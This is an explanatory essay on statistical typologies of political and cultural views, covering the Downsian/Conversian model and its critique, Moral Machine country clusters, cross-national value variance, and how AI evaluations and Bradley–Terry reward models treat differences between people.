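Downsians are named after Anthony Downs, whose 1957 theory of elections places voters along a line. The probability that person i says yes to question j is Λ(β<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>)), where x<sub>i</sub> is the person's position from liberal to conservative, α<sub>j</sub> is the position at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no, and β<sub>j</sub> measures how sharply the question divides liberals from conservatives. The function Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts any number into a probability. Suppose the question is whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, with β = 1.5 and α = 0.5. A liberal at −1 has about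 a 10% chance of saying yes, a voter at 0.5 has a 50% chance, and a conservative at 2 has about a 90% chance.

Conversians have genuine views that do not follow the left–right line. Their chance of saying yes varies by question but is the same for every Conversian. Inattentive people answer as if tossing a coin.

An idealized example with three questions shows how patterns of answers can separate the categories. Suppose the conservative position is least popular on question 1 and most popular on question 3. If Downsians answered without error, anyone who took the conservative side on one question would also take it on all later questions. Only four of the eight possible patterns would fit the line: LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC, where L is a liberal answer and C a conservative one. A centrist would answer LLC or LCC, whereas someone who answered CLL would not fit.

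Real answers contain errors, so the model estimates each person's probability of belonging to each category, as latent profile analysis does. The researchers found they needed at least 20 questions per person. They used large US election surveys from 2012 to 2018 and a 2010 survey in which 1,300 people answered 133 policy questions.

Fowler and colleagues estimated that 72.8% of 285,485 respondents were Downsian, 20.7% Conversian and 6.5% inattentive. They concluded that one dimension describes most Americans' policy views well, and that many people who give mixed answers are genuine centrists. Because they defined moderates as the middle third of the Downsians, moderates are by definition about 24% of all respondents.

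The shares varied a good deal between surveys. Conversians made up 32.3% of respondents in 2015 but 13.5% in 2017. It seems unlikely that more than half of them changed how they think about politics in two years, so the estimate probably depends heavily on which questions a survey includes.

The 2016 to 2018 surveys show how people in each category answered. Each figure is the percentage of a group who took the conservative position.

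| Conservative position | Conservative Downsians | Moderate Downsians | Liberal Downsians | Conversians | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban late-term abortion | 89% | 63% | 31% | 85% | 42% |
| Oppose same-sex marriage | 70% | 22% | 5% | 55% | 61% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 94% | 48% | 4% | 57% | 50% |
| Oppose stronger environmental enforcement | 94% | 43% | 3% | 26% | 55% |
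| Oppose a higher minimum wage | 74% | 20% | 4% | 19% | 39% |

Conversians are close to conservatives on abortion and closer to liberals on the minimum wage and the environment. They seem to have traditional social views and left-leaning economic ones. This outlook is recognizable, but those who hold it are only some of the people whose views do not fit on the left-right line.

The figures for moderates are harder to interpret. When 48% of a group want to repeal a law, the group is divided, but its members may still hold strong views. A yes-or-no question cannot identify a person with a moderate view, because everyone has to choose a side.

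### A line against a point

Broockman and Lauderdale object that the model does not treat its categories equally. The Downsian formula includes a position for each person, so it can describe a whole line of different voters, while the Conversian formula has nothing that varies between people and can describe only one profile of views, a single point. More people will usually be close to a line than to a point, whatever their opinions are really like.

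Converse himself expected people without an ideology to differ from one another. For example, he thought attitudes towards Black Americans might shape people's views on a particular set of issues. Sympathetic and hostile people would then take opposite positions on those issues, and the Conversian category cannot accommodate both.

An example shows how the model would classify people who fit none of its types. Suppose each voter has an economic score and a social score, where higher means more conservative. The Downsian line runs through everyone whose two scores are equal, and the Conversian point is at −1 on economics and +1 on social issues. A libertarian who scores +1 on economics and −1 on social issues is 2.8 units from the point but only 1.4 from the line, so the model would treat this person as a Downsian. The nearest place on the line is its centre, so the libertarian would also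 count as a moderate, despite not having a middling view on either set of issues.

If voters were spread evenly over a square from −2 to +2 on both scores, their economic and social views would be unrelated, so there would be no left–right ideology. Yet 79% would be closer to the line than to the point. This is only a rough picture, because the real model compares probabilities rather than distances and has a third category, but it shows how a large majority of voters can be classified as Downsians even when there is no left–right ideology.

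When Broockman and Lauderdale plotted the original survey data on two dimensions, they found much the same pattern. The Conversians formed a narrow cluster to one side of the line, while people with the opposite combination of views were usually Downsians. The cluster also leaned conservative in some years and liberal in others, which should not happen if Conversians are a stable type of voter.

Fowler and colleagues found that the share of Conversians falls if Downsians can have positions on two dimensions instead of one. They took this as a sign that public opinion has more structure than the number of Conversians implies. Broockman and Lauderdale attribute the drop to the same flaw, because the model gives all Conversians a single point, which fits even fewer people when the alternative is a plane rather than a line. Both readings could be right, since views organized along two dimensions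 do have structure. But people with positions on a plane are not left–right ideologues, and it is unsafe to infer their view on one issue from their overall ideology.

### Simulated voters with known views

How much the objection matters depends on how many people the model misclassifies. To measure this, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated three groups of 5,000 voters whose true views they knew. Each voter answered five questions in each of 15 policy areas. In the first group, a person's views in one area were unrelated to their views in any other. In the second, left–right ideology determined half the variation in each area, and in the third it determined all the variation. They then fitted the model to the combined answers.

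| True source of views | Classified as Downsian | Classified as Conversian | Classified as moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideology | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Ideology determines half | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Ideology determines everything | 94% | 6% | 18% |

The last column shows people who count as both Downsian and moderate. The model treated three-quarters of the voters without an ideology as ideologues, and most of those as moderates. In all three groups, a third of people's true views on the issues were moderate, so the model should not have labelled voters without an ideology moderate more often than the others. The groups were the same size, so about half of the voters the model labelled moderate had no ideology.

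Other simulations in the critique's *Online Appendix* had even higher error rates. One added a group of libertarians who all shared the same views. The model put all of them in the Conversian category, leaving no room for anyone else, and classified 97% of the voters without an ideology as Downsians. In another, voters' opinions depended on their feelings about 25 social groups, such as trade unions, and each group affected only some voters and some questions. The model classified 90% of these voters as Downsians.

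The model's accuracy depends on how many policy areas a survey covers and how many questions it includes on each. Across 24 combinations of these numbers, the average share of non-ideologues whom the model misclassified ranged from 3% to 84%. It did well when there were many areas and only one question about each, because a non-ideologue's answers are then all unrelated, as the Conversian formula assumes. It does worse when a survey includes several questions about an area such as guns or immigration. People's answers within each area are then correlated, and the model can account for the correlation only by placing those people on the left–right line.

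These simulations depend on assumptions about voters that may not be realistic, but a further test avoids most of that problem. For each of the original surveys, Broockman and Lauderdale generated artificial data with the same number of people, average answers and missing answers, and approximately the same correlations between questions. But they drew every artificial voter's views from one distribution, based on bell curves, with no Downsians or Conversians in it. The model estimated nearly the same share of Downsians as it had in the real data.

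This is the most damaging result for the 72.8% figure. The estimate seems to depend almost entirely on the correlations between questions, and correlations alone cannot show whether a population contains types. Fowler and colleagues' model recovered the right shares in their own simulations, but they had generated the simulated data from the model itself. The simulations therefore showed that the method works if its assumptions are true, but did not test those assumptions.

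When a model can describe people by either types or a dimension, it tends to favour the more flexible description. Here that was the dimension, but a model that set one line against 20 freely placed points would favour types. Researchers can guard against this bias by fitting the same model to artificial data whose structure is known, as Broockman and Lauderdale did and as users of the comparison curve fit index routinely do. If data without types produce the same percentages as real data, the percentages are not evidence of how many people belong to each type.

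### Are there many genuine moderates?

The flaw in the model does not show that genuine moderates are rare. Fowler and colleagues also checked whether the people they called moderates gave moderate answers, and some of that evidence still holds. The 2010 survey included questions on whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. Moderate Downsians were the most likely to reject both proposals, as we would expect of centrists.

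They also looked at answers that 2,584 people gave in 2014 to questions not used to fit the model. Moderate Downsians were less likely than liberals or conservatives to take extreme positions. But they counted a position as extreme if fewer than 35% of respondents supported it. Someone who took a left-wing position on the minimum wage by wanting it raised, and a right-wing position on late-term abortion by wanting it banned, would not count as extreme, because both positions are popular.

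Evidence from questions with more than two possible answers supports the opposite conclusion. Broockman and Lauderdale cite an earlier study by Broockman, which found that on the typical issue only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties' policies. People with a mix of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to support such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives.

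More recently, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and used a large language model to group the descriptions. Strength In Numbers (2026) reports that most self-described moderates wanted a party of the left or the right, one focused on the cost of living, or one opposed to the political system. Few wanted a centrist party. These groups also came from a clustering procedure, and people who call themselves moderate are not necessarily in the middle of a left–right scale. Still, the result fits the view that "moderate" covers people who want different things.

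The dispute has practical consequences because these voters help decide elections. Among people who switched parties between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections, Fowler and colleagues classified 65% as Downsians, mostly with moderate scores, and 32% as Conversians. If the Downsians are centrists, a party can appeal to most of them by adopting centrist policies. If many of them are libertarians, religious supporters of the welfare state and others with mixed views, a policy halfway between the parties may satisfy few of them.

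Better data could settle much of this. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering several positions on each issue, including moderate ones, and asking the same people again later. For person i's answer to question j at time t, they propose

y<sub>ijt</sub> = β<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>j</sub>) + ν<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ijt</sub>

The first term is what the person's ideology predicts. The second, ν<sub>ij</sub>, is a lasting personal departure from that prediction, and ε<sub>ijt</sub> is noise that changes from one survey to the next. Suppose a conservative supports abortion rights. In a single survey, the answer could be a real conviction or a slip. If the same person gives it three times over two years, it is probably a conviction and belongs in ν<sub>ij</sub>. With enough questions, a researcher could then estimate how ideological each person is without sorting anyone into Downsians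 and Conversians.

### People who organize their views differently

The models so far mostly describe where people stand, but people may also differ in which of their opinions go together. Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014), in *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics*, looked for such differences with relational class analysis, a method that groups people whose answers follow the same pattern, even if the answers are opposed.

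A survey might have two economic questions followed by two social ones, each answered on a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 5 (most conservative). A libertarian might answer 5, 5, 1, 1, while a religious supporter of the welfare state might answer 1, 1, 5, 5. They disagree on all four questions, so ordinary clustering would put them in different groups. Relational class analysis would put them together, because both combine conservative answers on one topic with liberal answers on the other. These are the two voters who did not fit the single Conversian point.

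Baldassarri and Goldberg found three groups. Ideologues stick fairly closely to the usual liberal or conservative package of views. Agnostics' opinions are only weakly linked to one another. Alternatives are socially liberal and economically conservative, or the reverse, according to The Society Pages' account of the study.

If such groups exist, weak constraint across a whole population does not necessarily mean that individuals' opinions are disorganized. Suppose economic and social conservatism correlate at 0.6 in one half of the population and at −0.6 in the other, and that the two halves have the same averages and spread. The correlation across the whole population is then zero, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would miss the close relationship between economic and social views within each half.

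But a method that sorts people by the pattern of their answers can create this contrast when outlooks vary continuously. Suppose economic and social scores each follow a bell curve and are unrelated. If one group contains everyone who is on the same side of the average on both scores, and a second group contains everyone else, the correlation will be about 0.64 in the first group and −0.64 in the second, even though the population contains no types. Opposite correlations are therefore weak evidence for types if researchers used the same answers to form the groups.

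Differences that researchers can observe without using those answers are more persuasive. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) reports that income and religiosity appeared to be the root causes of conflict between people's economic and moral views in Goldberg's research. Over 20 years, rich and secular people increasingly let their economic beliefs decide which party to support, while poor and religious people gave priority to their moral beliefs. Most people in both groups ended up favouring the Republicans. A researcher could divide a new sample by income and religiosity alone and check whether economic and social views correlate differently in each group. That would test whether people organize their views differently, although the differences could still be a matter of degree.

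A model that uses the same correlation for everyone could make opposite mistakes about different people. Among ideologues, those who support higher taxes are more likely to support same-sex marriage, but among alternatives they are less likely to.

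## Grouping countries and cultures by their morality

Some typologies sort countries instead of people, using labels such as "Eastern", "collectivist" and "honour culture". AI researchers use similar labels when they check whose values a language model reflects. To make such a typology, researchers average the answers of each country's respondents, measure how far apart the averages are, and group the countries or plot them on a map. Averaging removes the differences between people in the same country, so a country can fit neatly into a group even if its residents have little in common.

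### How the Moral Machine produced three clusters

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it cannot avoid killing someone. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy.

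The dilemmas tested nine preferences, such as sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, and people who cross legally over those who don't. The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. Worldwide, the chance of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. Because the car spares one side or the other in a dilemma about age, this means visitors chose the young about three times in four.

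Awad and colleagues calculated the nine preferences separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then standardized each preference by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation. If the average preference for the young were 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.05, a country at 0.42 would score −1.4. The distance between countries A and B is

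d(A, B) = √ Σ<sub>i</sub> (z<sub>Ai</sub> − z<sub>Bi</sub>)²

where z<sub>Ai</sub> is country A's standardized score on preference i.

The clustering method, named after the statistician Joe Ward, starts with every country in its own group. At each step it merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. Merging groups of n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> countries whose centres are d apart adds n<sub>A</sub>n<sub>B</sub> / (n<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub>) × d². This produces a tree running from 130 separate countries to a single group. The researcher decides where to cut the tree, and Awad and colleagues cut it to give three groups.

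| Cluster | Some of its members | Preferences compared with the other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, many European countries | Stronger for letting the car stay on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker for sparing the young and people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and its overseas territories | Stronger for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status; weaker for sparing humans over pets |

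These contrasts are relative to other countries. In a chart of 87 countries, the preference for the young lies roughly between 0.4 and 0.6, so people in "Eastern" countries still favour the young by a wide margin. Standardizing gives all nine preferences equal weight in the distances between countries, including any that barely vary.

Much the same clusters appeared when the researchers used only decisions that people made from the pictures, without opening the written description, so the clusters aren't an accident of language. The differences between countries are also more than noise, since the further a country's culture is from that of the United States on an independent survey measure, the more its Moral Machine preferences differ from American ones (a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries).

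But a method that merges countries step by step will produce groups from any data. Suppose six countries lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a single scale. Ward's method can pair them off into three groups of two, even though the gaps between neighbours are all equal. Awad and colleagues compared Ward's method with two other ways of merging groups, using two indices of how compact and well separated the groups are. With fewer than ten groups, one index favoured Ward's method and the other favoured one of the alternatives. Neither comparison tested whether the countries form groups at all.

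To see how well the grouping matches known cultural regions, the researchers cut the tree more finely, into nine groups, and compared these with the nine cultural zones of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a well-known chart of the world's values. If each group is labeled with its most common zone, the label is correct for 59% of the countries, or 54% if no two groups can share a label. Both figures are far higher than random groupings achieved, but some of the groupings are surprising. Sri Lanka is in a group with Germany and the Nordic countries, Vietnam and Tunisia are with Britain and the United States, Brazil is with Russia and Poland, and Kenya is alone.

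The visitors were also unrepresentative. They chose to play, about 70% of them were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties with a university education. When the researchers reweighted the American sample to match the census by age, sex, income and education, only one preference changed much, and it was among the weakest. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics did not distort most of the American results much, but the reweighting could not rule out distortion from other traits that lead people to visit a website about self-driving cars.

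The experiment is much less informative about individuals. If people in a country spare the young in 75% of decisions, they may all share that tendency, or three-quarters of them may always spare the young and the rest never do. A session had 13 dilemmas, only two of which focused on age, so most visitors answered too few questions to distinguish these cases.

### Cultural maps and cultural labels

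The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built their map from the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered about 100 countries. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, obedience, national pride) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. In 2000 Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported that two such axes accounted for about 70% of the differences between countries on ten indicators.

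The map places each country along two dimensions. Researchers then add zones, such as "Protestant Europe" and "Confucian", by drawing borders around countries with a shared religious or linguistic history. The zones show that history and values are related, but not that there are gaps between one zone and the next.

A second typology divides countries into **individualist** and **collectivist**. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on individualism using surveys of IBM employees. In individualist cultures, people mainly look after their own interests, while in collectivist ones they belong to tight groups that protect them in return for loyalty. Hofstede's index is a scale, but researchers often split it into two groups. *Values, Norms, and Peer Effects on Weight Status* (2017) classified 21 countries with scores from 27 to 89, labeling those above 60 individualistic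 and the rest collectivistic. This puts Poland, at 60, in the same group as Portugal, at 27, and in a different group from Finland, at 63.

A third typology groups cultures by what gives a person worth. In a **dignity** culture, everyone is born with worth that nobody can take away. In an **honour** culture, people must claim and defend their worth, because an unanswered insult can destroy it. In a **face** culture, worth depends on playing one's part in a hierarchy well and on having others recognize that one has done so. Researchers usually associate dignity with northern Europe and North America, honour with the Mediterranean, the Middle East and Latin America, and face with East Asia.

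Vivian Vignoles and colleagues tested the contrast between an independent West and an interdependent East in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016). They developed a questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 countries and then gave it to 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. If the contrast were right, people who saw themselves as independent in one respect would tend to do so in others. Instead, the researchers needed seven dimensions:

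- seeing oneself as different from others or similar to them
- seeing oneself as separate from others or connected to them
- making one's own decisions or being open to influence
- relying on oneself or on others
- behaving consistently or adapting to the situation
- expressing oneself or keeping the peace
- putting one's own interests or other people's first.

Cultural groups emphasized different mixtures of independence and interdependence, depending on their wealth and religious heritage as well as their individualism. A country can therefore be "Western" on one dimension and "Eastern" on another, and labeling the whole country as one or the other hides that difference.

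*Neither Eastern nor Western* (2023), by Ayse Uskul and colleagues, compared people from Spain, Italy, Greece, Turkey, Cyprus, Lebanon and Egypt with people from Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea. The Mediterranean samples were more independent than both the Western and East Asian samples in some ways, such as seeing themselves as different, self-reliant and self-expressive, and more interdependent than both in others, such as feeling connected and committed to people close to them. A single scale from East to West would probably have placed them somewhere in the middle despite these differences.

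Uskul and colleagues had predicted a distinctive mixture, because defending one's honour takes assertiveness as well as loyalty to one's family. The result therefore supports the idea that honour matters in the region, but it is weaker evidence that honour cultures are a distinct type. The researchers chose the three regions in advance, and comparing three distant regions cannot show whether the countries between them would have intermediate results.

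### How much a country label says about a person

Even a well-chosen label for a country may describe its people poorly. To measure how poorly, researchers split the variance in people's answers into differences between countries and differences within them. The share between countries would be 100% if everyone in the same country gave the same answer, and 0% if every country had the same average.

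Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three large datasets covering students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and representative samples from 62 countries worldwide. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the data refute strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for culturally shared values. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, report that country explains on average only 2% to 12% of the variance in values between individuals.

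The table translates those percentages into predictions, which are easier to judge. It compares two quite different countries, one a standard deviation above the average country and one a standard deviation below it, on the assumption that scores follow bell curves.

| Share of variance between countries | Typical error in guessing a person's score from their country (1 = not knowing the country) | Chance that a random person from the higher country outscores one from the lower |
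|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 58% |
| 12% | 0.94 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 92% |

Fischer and Schwartz's range implies that knowing Anna's country would reduce the typical error in guessing her score on a value by between 1% and about 6%. Personality differs even less between countries. In *Personality traits across countries*, country explained 1.8% of the variance on average.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) gives a higher estimate. It combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's four cultural dimensions, and found that 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries and the rest within them. But each data point was the average of a whole sample, such as a group of managers or students, which had already removed most of the differences between individuals. Comparing individuals would probably have given a smaller share between countries.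 The paper cites two such estimates for Hofstede's survey, 4.2% from Hofstede himself and 1% to 7% from a later reanalysis. The paper also merged some countries into regions, such as the Arab countries and most of Africa, which could have lowered its estimate by hiding differences between those countries.

They also looked for better ways to group people. Occupation, with only seven categories, accounted for about half the variance in power distance, meaning how far people accept inequality of power as normal. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

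Their broader claim, that almost every other characteristic they tried is better than country, is less secure. They based it largely on the F-statistic, but the relevant measure for predicting a person's values is the share of variance explained. The F-statistic divides the variance between groups by the number of groups minus one. If occupation and country explained the same share of variance, occupation's F-statistic would be about five times as large, because occupation has seven categories and country has 32. For masculinity, Hofstede's name for a preference for competition over care, occupation explained less of the variance than country (12.8% against 18.5%) but had the higher F-statistic (18.3 against 6.2).

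Taras and colleagues then used latent class analysis to estimate how many cultures there are. For individualism, the best solution had four classes: a collectivist one with poorer people, an individualist one with richer people, and two in between. We would expect this pattern if the software had cut a continuous scale into four pieces. The other three dimensions needed seven or eight classes. Like Magun and colleagues' value classes, these classes cross national borders.

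Low figures for abstract values could understate how much countries differ in practice. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which a given value mattered. The examples differed between countries, but in a second study people could usually match examples from another country to the right value. The researchers also cite a finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less, a difference that a questionnaire about equality in general would miss.

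### Why a pattern among countries may not hold among people

Researchers often find that countries that score high on one value also score high on another. This doesn't show that people who hold the first value tend to hold the second, and inferring that it does is a common mistake called the ecological fallacy. An invented example with three people in each of three countries shows how wrong the inference can be. The first number in each pair is the person's concern for equality, and the second is their loyalty to their group.

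| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Second person | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Third person | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Equality and loyalty rise together perfectly among the country averages, so their correlation is +1. Within every country, the people who care more about equality are less loyal, and the correlation is −1. Across all nine people, it is zero. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The correlation between country averages depends on whatever makes countries differ, such as wealth or history, while the correlation within a country depends on what makes people in the same country differ.

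This can happen in real data. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues report in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* that Hofstede identified four value dimensions among countries but found no matching dimensions among individuals. Schwartz also uses different sets of values for people and for countries. Hofstede's individualism is therefore a property of countries, and a person cannot straightforwardly score high or low on it. In the Moral Machine data, people in individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives (a rank correlation of 0.5 across 87 countries), but this does not show that the individualists within each country have the stronger preference.

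The relationship between values can also differ between countries. Hanel and colleagues report that in most European countries, people who valued equality in general tended to support gender equality, but in Turkey the two were slightly negatively related. In 2011, Angela Leung and Dov Cohen published similar findings from experiments with participants from honour, face and dignity cultures. They divided people by whether they endorsed or rejected ideals such as answering an insult with violence. The kind of person who was most helpful and honest in one culture was the least helpful and honest in another.

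These results are a problem for a simple typology of people as well as for one of countries. If endorsing violence in defence of honour goes with honesty in one place and dishonesty in another, a "type" defined by that endorsement would not describe the same moral outlook everywhere. But the results also show that culture matters, since pooling data across cultures could make opposite patterns cancel out.

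### The case for comparing countries

Defenders of national comparisons accept that individuals vary widely but argue that critics are measuring the wrong thing. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) clustered 299 regions in 28 countries by their average values, using World Values Survey data. Most regions grouped with others from the same country, and regions from different countries seldom mixed.

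This is compatible with the low percentages for individuals. If 5% of the variance in a value lies between countries, country averages have a standard deviation of 0.22, where 1 is the standard deviation across all individuals. In a random sample of 400 people from one region, chance would move the average by only about 0.05. If regions of the same country have similar true averages, their measured averages will be close together compared with the distances between countries, even though a person's own score is almost no help in predicting where they live.

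In *On "Nationology"* (2021), Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues use this effect to defend the study of national cultures in general. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people towards a common centre, and argue that averaging removes random and arbitrary variation and leaves the culture itself. When they average individuals by town or region, most of the remaining variation in values is between nations.

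Their argument shows that national averages are real and measurable. It is less convincing as a reason to disregard the variation around them, because averaging removes lasting disagreement as well as noise. If half of a country's people reject abortion and half accept it, a survey can estimate the average view very precisely, but hardly anyone may hold that view.

Small differences in averages can still have large effects on a society. If half the people in one country support a law, and average opinion in a second country is a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable, about 60% of people in the second country will support it, which may be enough to pass it. Differences are proportionally larger at the extremes. If the second country's average is half a standard deviation higher, 6.7% of its people will be more than two standard deviations above the first country's average, compared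 with 2.3% of people in the first country. Averages can therefore help explain why countries have different laws, even though they are not a reliable guide to what any one person thinks.

National averages also change, and not always in the same direction. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries had diverged on 27 of 40 values. They diverged most on the importance of obedience in children and on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified. Many people regard these as moral questions. The spread between country averages more than doubled for homosexuality.

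In the first surveys of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis said obedience was an important quality in a child. In the latest, 18% and 49% did. A typology made in the 1980s would have put the two countries close together on this question, but one made now would separate them. Jackson and Medvedev found that geographical closeness became a stronger predictor of similar values over the same period. That supports the idea of cultural regions, though neighbours would also resemble each other if values changed gradually across a continent.

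Researchers can compare countries without sorting them into types. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*, adapted a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no question and two countries of equal weight, the cultural distance is

F = (H<sub>T</sub> − H<sub>S</sub>) / H<sub>T</sub>

where H is the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. H<sub>T</sub> is that chance when both people come from the combined population, and H<sub>S</sub> is the average chance when both come from the same country. If 80% of people say yes in one country and 40% in the other, H<sub>T</sub> is 0.48, H<sub>S</sub> is 0.40, and the distance is 0.17. The researchers average such comparisons over many questions. The result depends on how all the answers are distributed in each country, so it takes account of disagreement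 at home, and nobody has to decide where the West ends.

Awad and colleagues compared their Moral Machine results with countries' distances from the United States on an earlier version of this measure. The most distant countries on their chart are only about 0.25 from the United States, on a scale that runs to 1.

### Country labels in tests of AI models

Countries are a convenient reference for AI researchers because international surveys already report how people in each one answered. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed studies of pluralistic alignment and found 29 that stated both an aim and a human population to compare a model with. Some stated several aims or populations, giving 38 combinations, of which 17 used a country or region as the reference. Ten of these concerned whether a model gives each answer as often as people in a country do, and seven concerned whether a model can adopt a country's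 perspective when asked. None of the 17 tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a country.

To test frequencies, researchers usually ask a model a survey question many times, or read off the probability it assigns to each answer, and compare the result with each country's responses. GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions that Anthropic researchers published in 2023, is used this way. Other studies place models on a cultural map. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the Inglehart–Welzel questions. By default, all five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. Telling the later models to answer as a person from a particular country moved their answers closer to that country's actual position for 71% to 81% of countries.

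The Moral Machine has also been used to test language models. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated its dilemmas into more than 100 languages and gave them to 19 models. How closely a model agreed with human preferences varied considerably by language. But a language is a rough substitute for a country. Spanish, for example, would combine Spain with Mexico, which are in different Moral Machine clusters.

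Such tests assume that a model has stable values that a questionnaire can reveal. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined that assumption and two others in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that:

- changing the format of the questions could change which values a model appeared to hold
- a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others
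- telling a model to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects.

They concluded that minor choices of method can decide an evaluation's result, and that researchers who report only some of the evidence can easily give a misleading picture of a model. Their experiments used models more than a year old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. The method will still have this weakness for any model whose answers vary with the wording.

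The small differences between countries make this weakness worse. Suppose 12% of the variance in a value lies between countries, and a new wording shifts a model's average answer by 0.3 of the standard deviation across individuals. That would be a minor change for a person, but it could move a model from the middle of the ranking of countries past about 30% of them. The same model might therefore look typical of different countries under different wordings. Before reporting that a model has "Western" values, a developer should at least repeat the test with several wordings and answer formats, and report how often the nearest country changes.

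Khan and colleagues' second finding is also what one would expect if cultures differ along several dimensions. Vignoles and colleagues needed seven dimensions to describe how people see themselves, which showed that a society's position on one does not reliably predict its position on the others. A test that covers a few questions about obedience and religion therefore cannot show that a model represents a country's views on euthanasia or the treatment of animals.

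Matching a country's average is also too easy a target. A model that always gives the average Brazilian answer when told to answer as a Brazilian will do well on a test of averages, but it stereotypes Brazilians by leaving out the variation among them. On Fischer and Schwartz's figures, 88% or more of the variance lies within countries. A test of the full distribution of answers to each question would catch this error, but a model could pass it and still combine the answers wrongly, for example by giving the right number of religious and egalitarian answers to the wrong simulated people. Detecting this would require each respondent's answers to many questions, which national percentages do not contain.

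## How AI preference models represent differences between people

National percentages do not show which answers came from the same person, and the data that developers use to train language models often do not either. Developers typically pool everyone's choices, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. If the reward model cannot represent differences between people, the language model cannot learn those differences from the reward model's scores.

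### One scale for everyone

The standard reward model gives each response a to a prompt x a score, r(x, a). It turns scores into predictions with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))</sup>)

If responses a and b have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one. If a's score is 1 higher than b's, the chance that people choose a is 73%, and if it is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If 80% of people choose a, its score will be about 1.39 higher than b's.

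The formula has no term for the person choosing. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula assumes everyone shares one preference and treats disagreement as noise. A lead of 1.39 could mean that everyone prefers a but picks b one time in five, or that four people in five always pick a and one in five always picks b. In terms of latent class analysis, the standard model puts everyone in a single type. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

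*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares using one preference model for everyone to inventing a single user whose preferences match the population's average. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another. Always giving the first answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. To do better, a system must know something about the person asking.

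The benefit of distinguishing between users depends on how much their preferences differ. If half the population chooses answer A over answer B 80% of the time and the other half does so 20% of the time, giving everyone the same answer matches people's choices 50% of the time, while choosing an answer for each person matches them 80% of the time. If everyone has the same preferences, distinguishing between users has no benefit, and Barreto and colleagues show that a model that does so may need more training data to reach the same accuracy as one that doesn't.

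### Separate reward models for hidden groups

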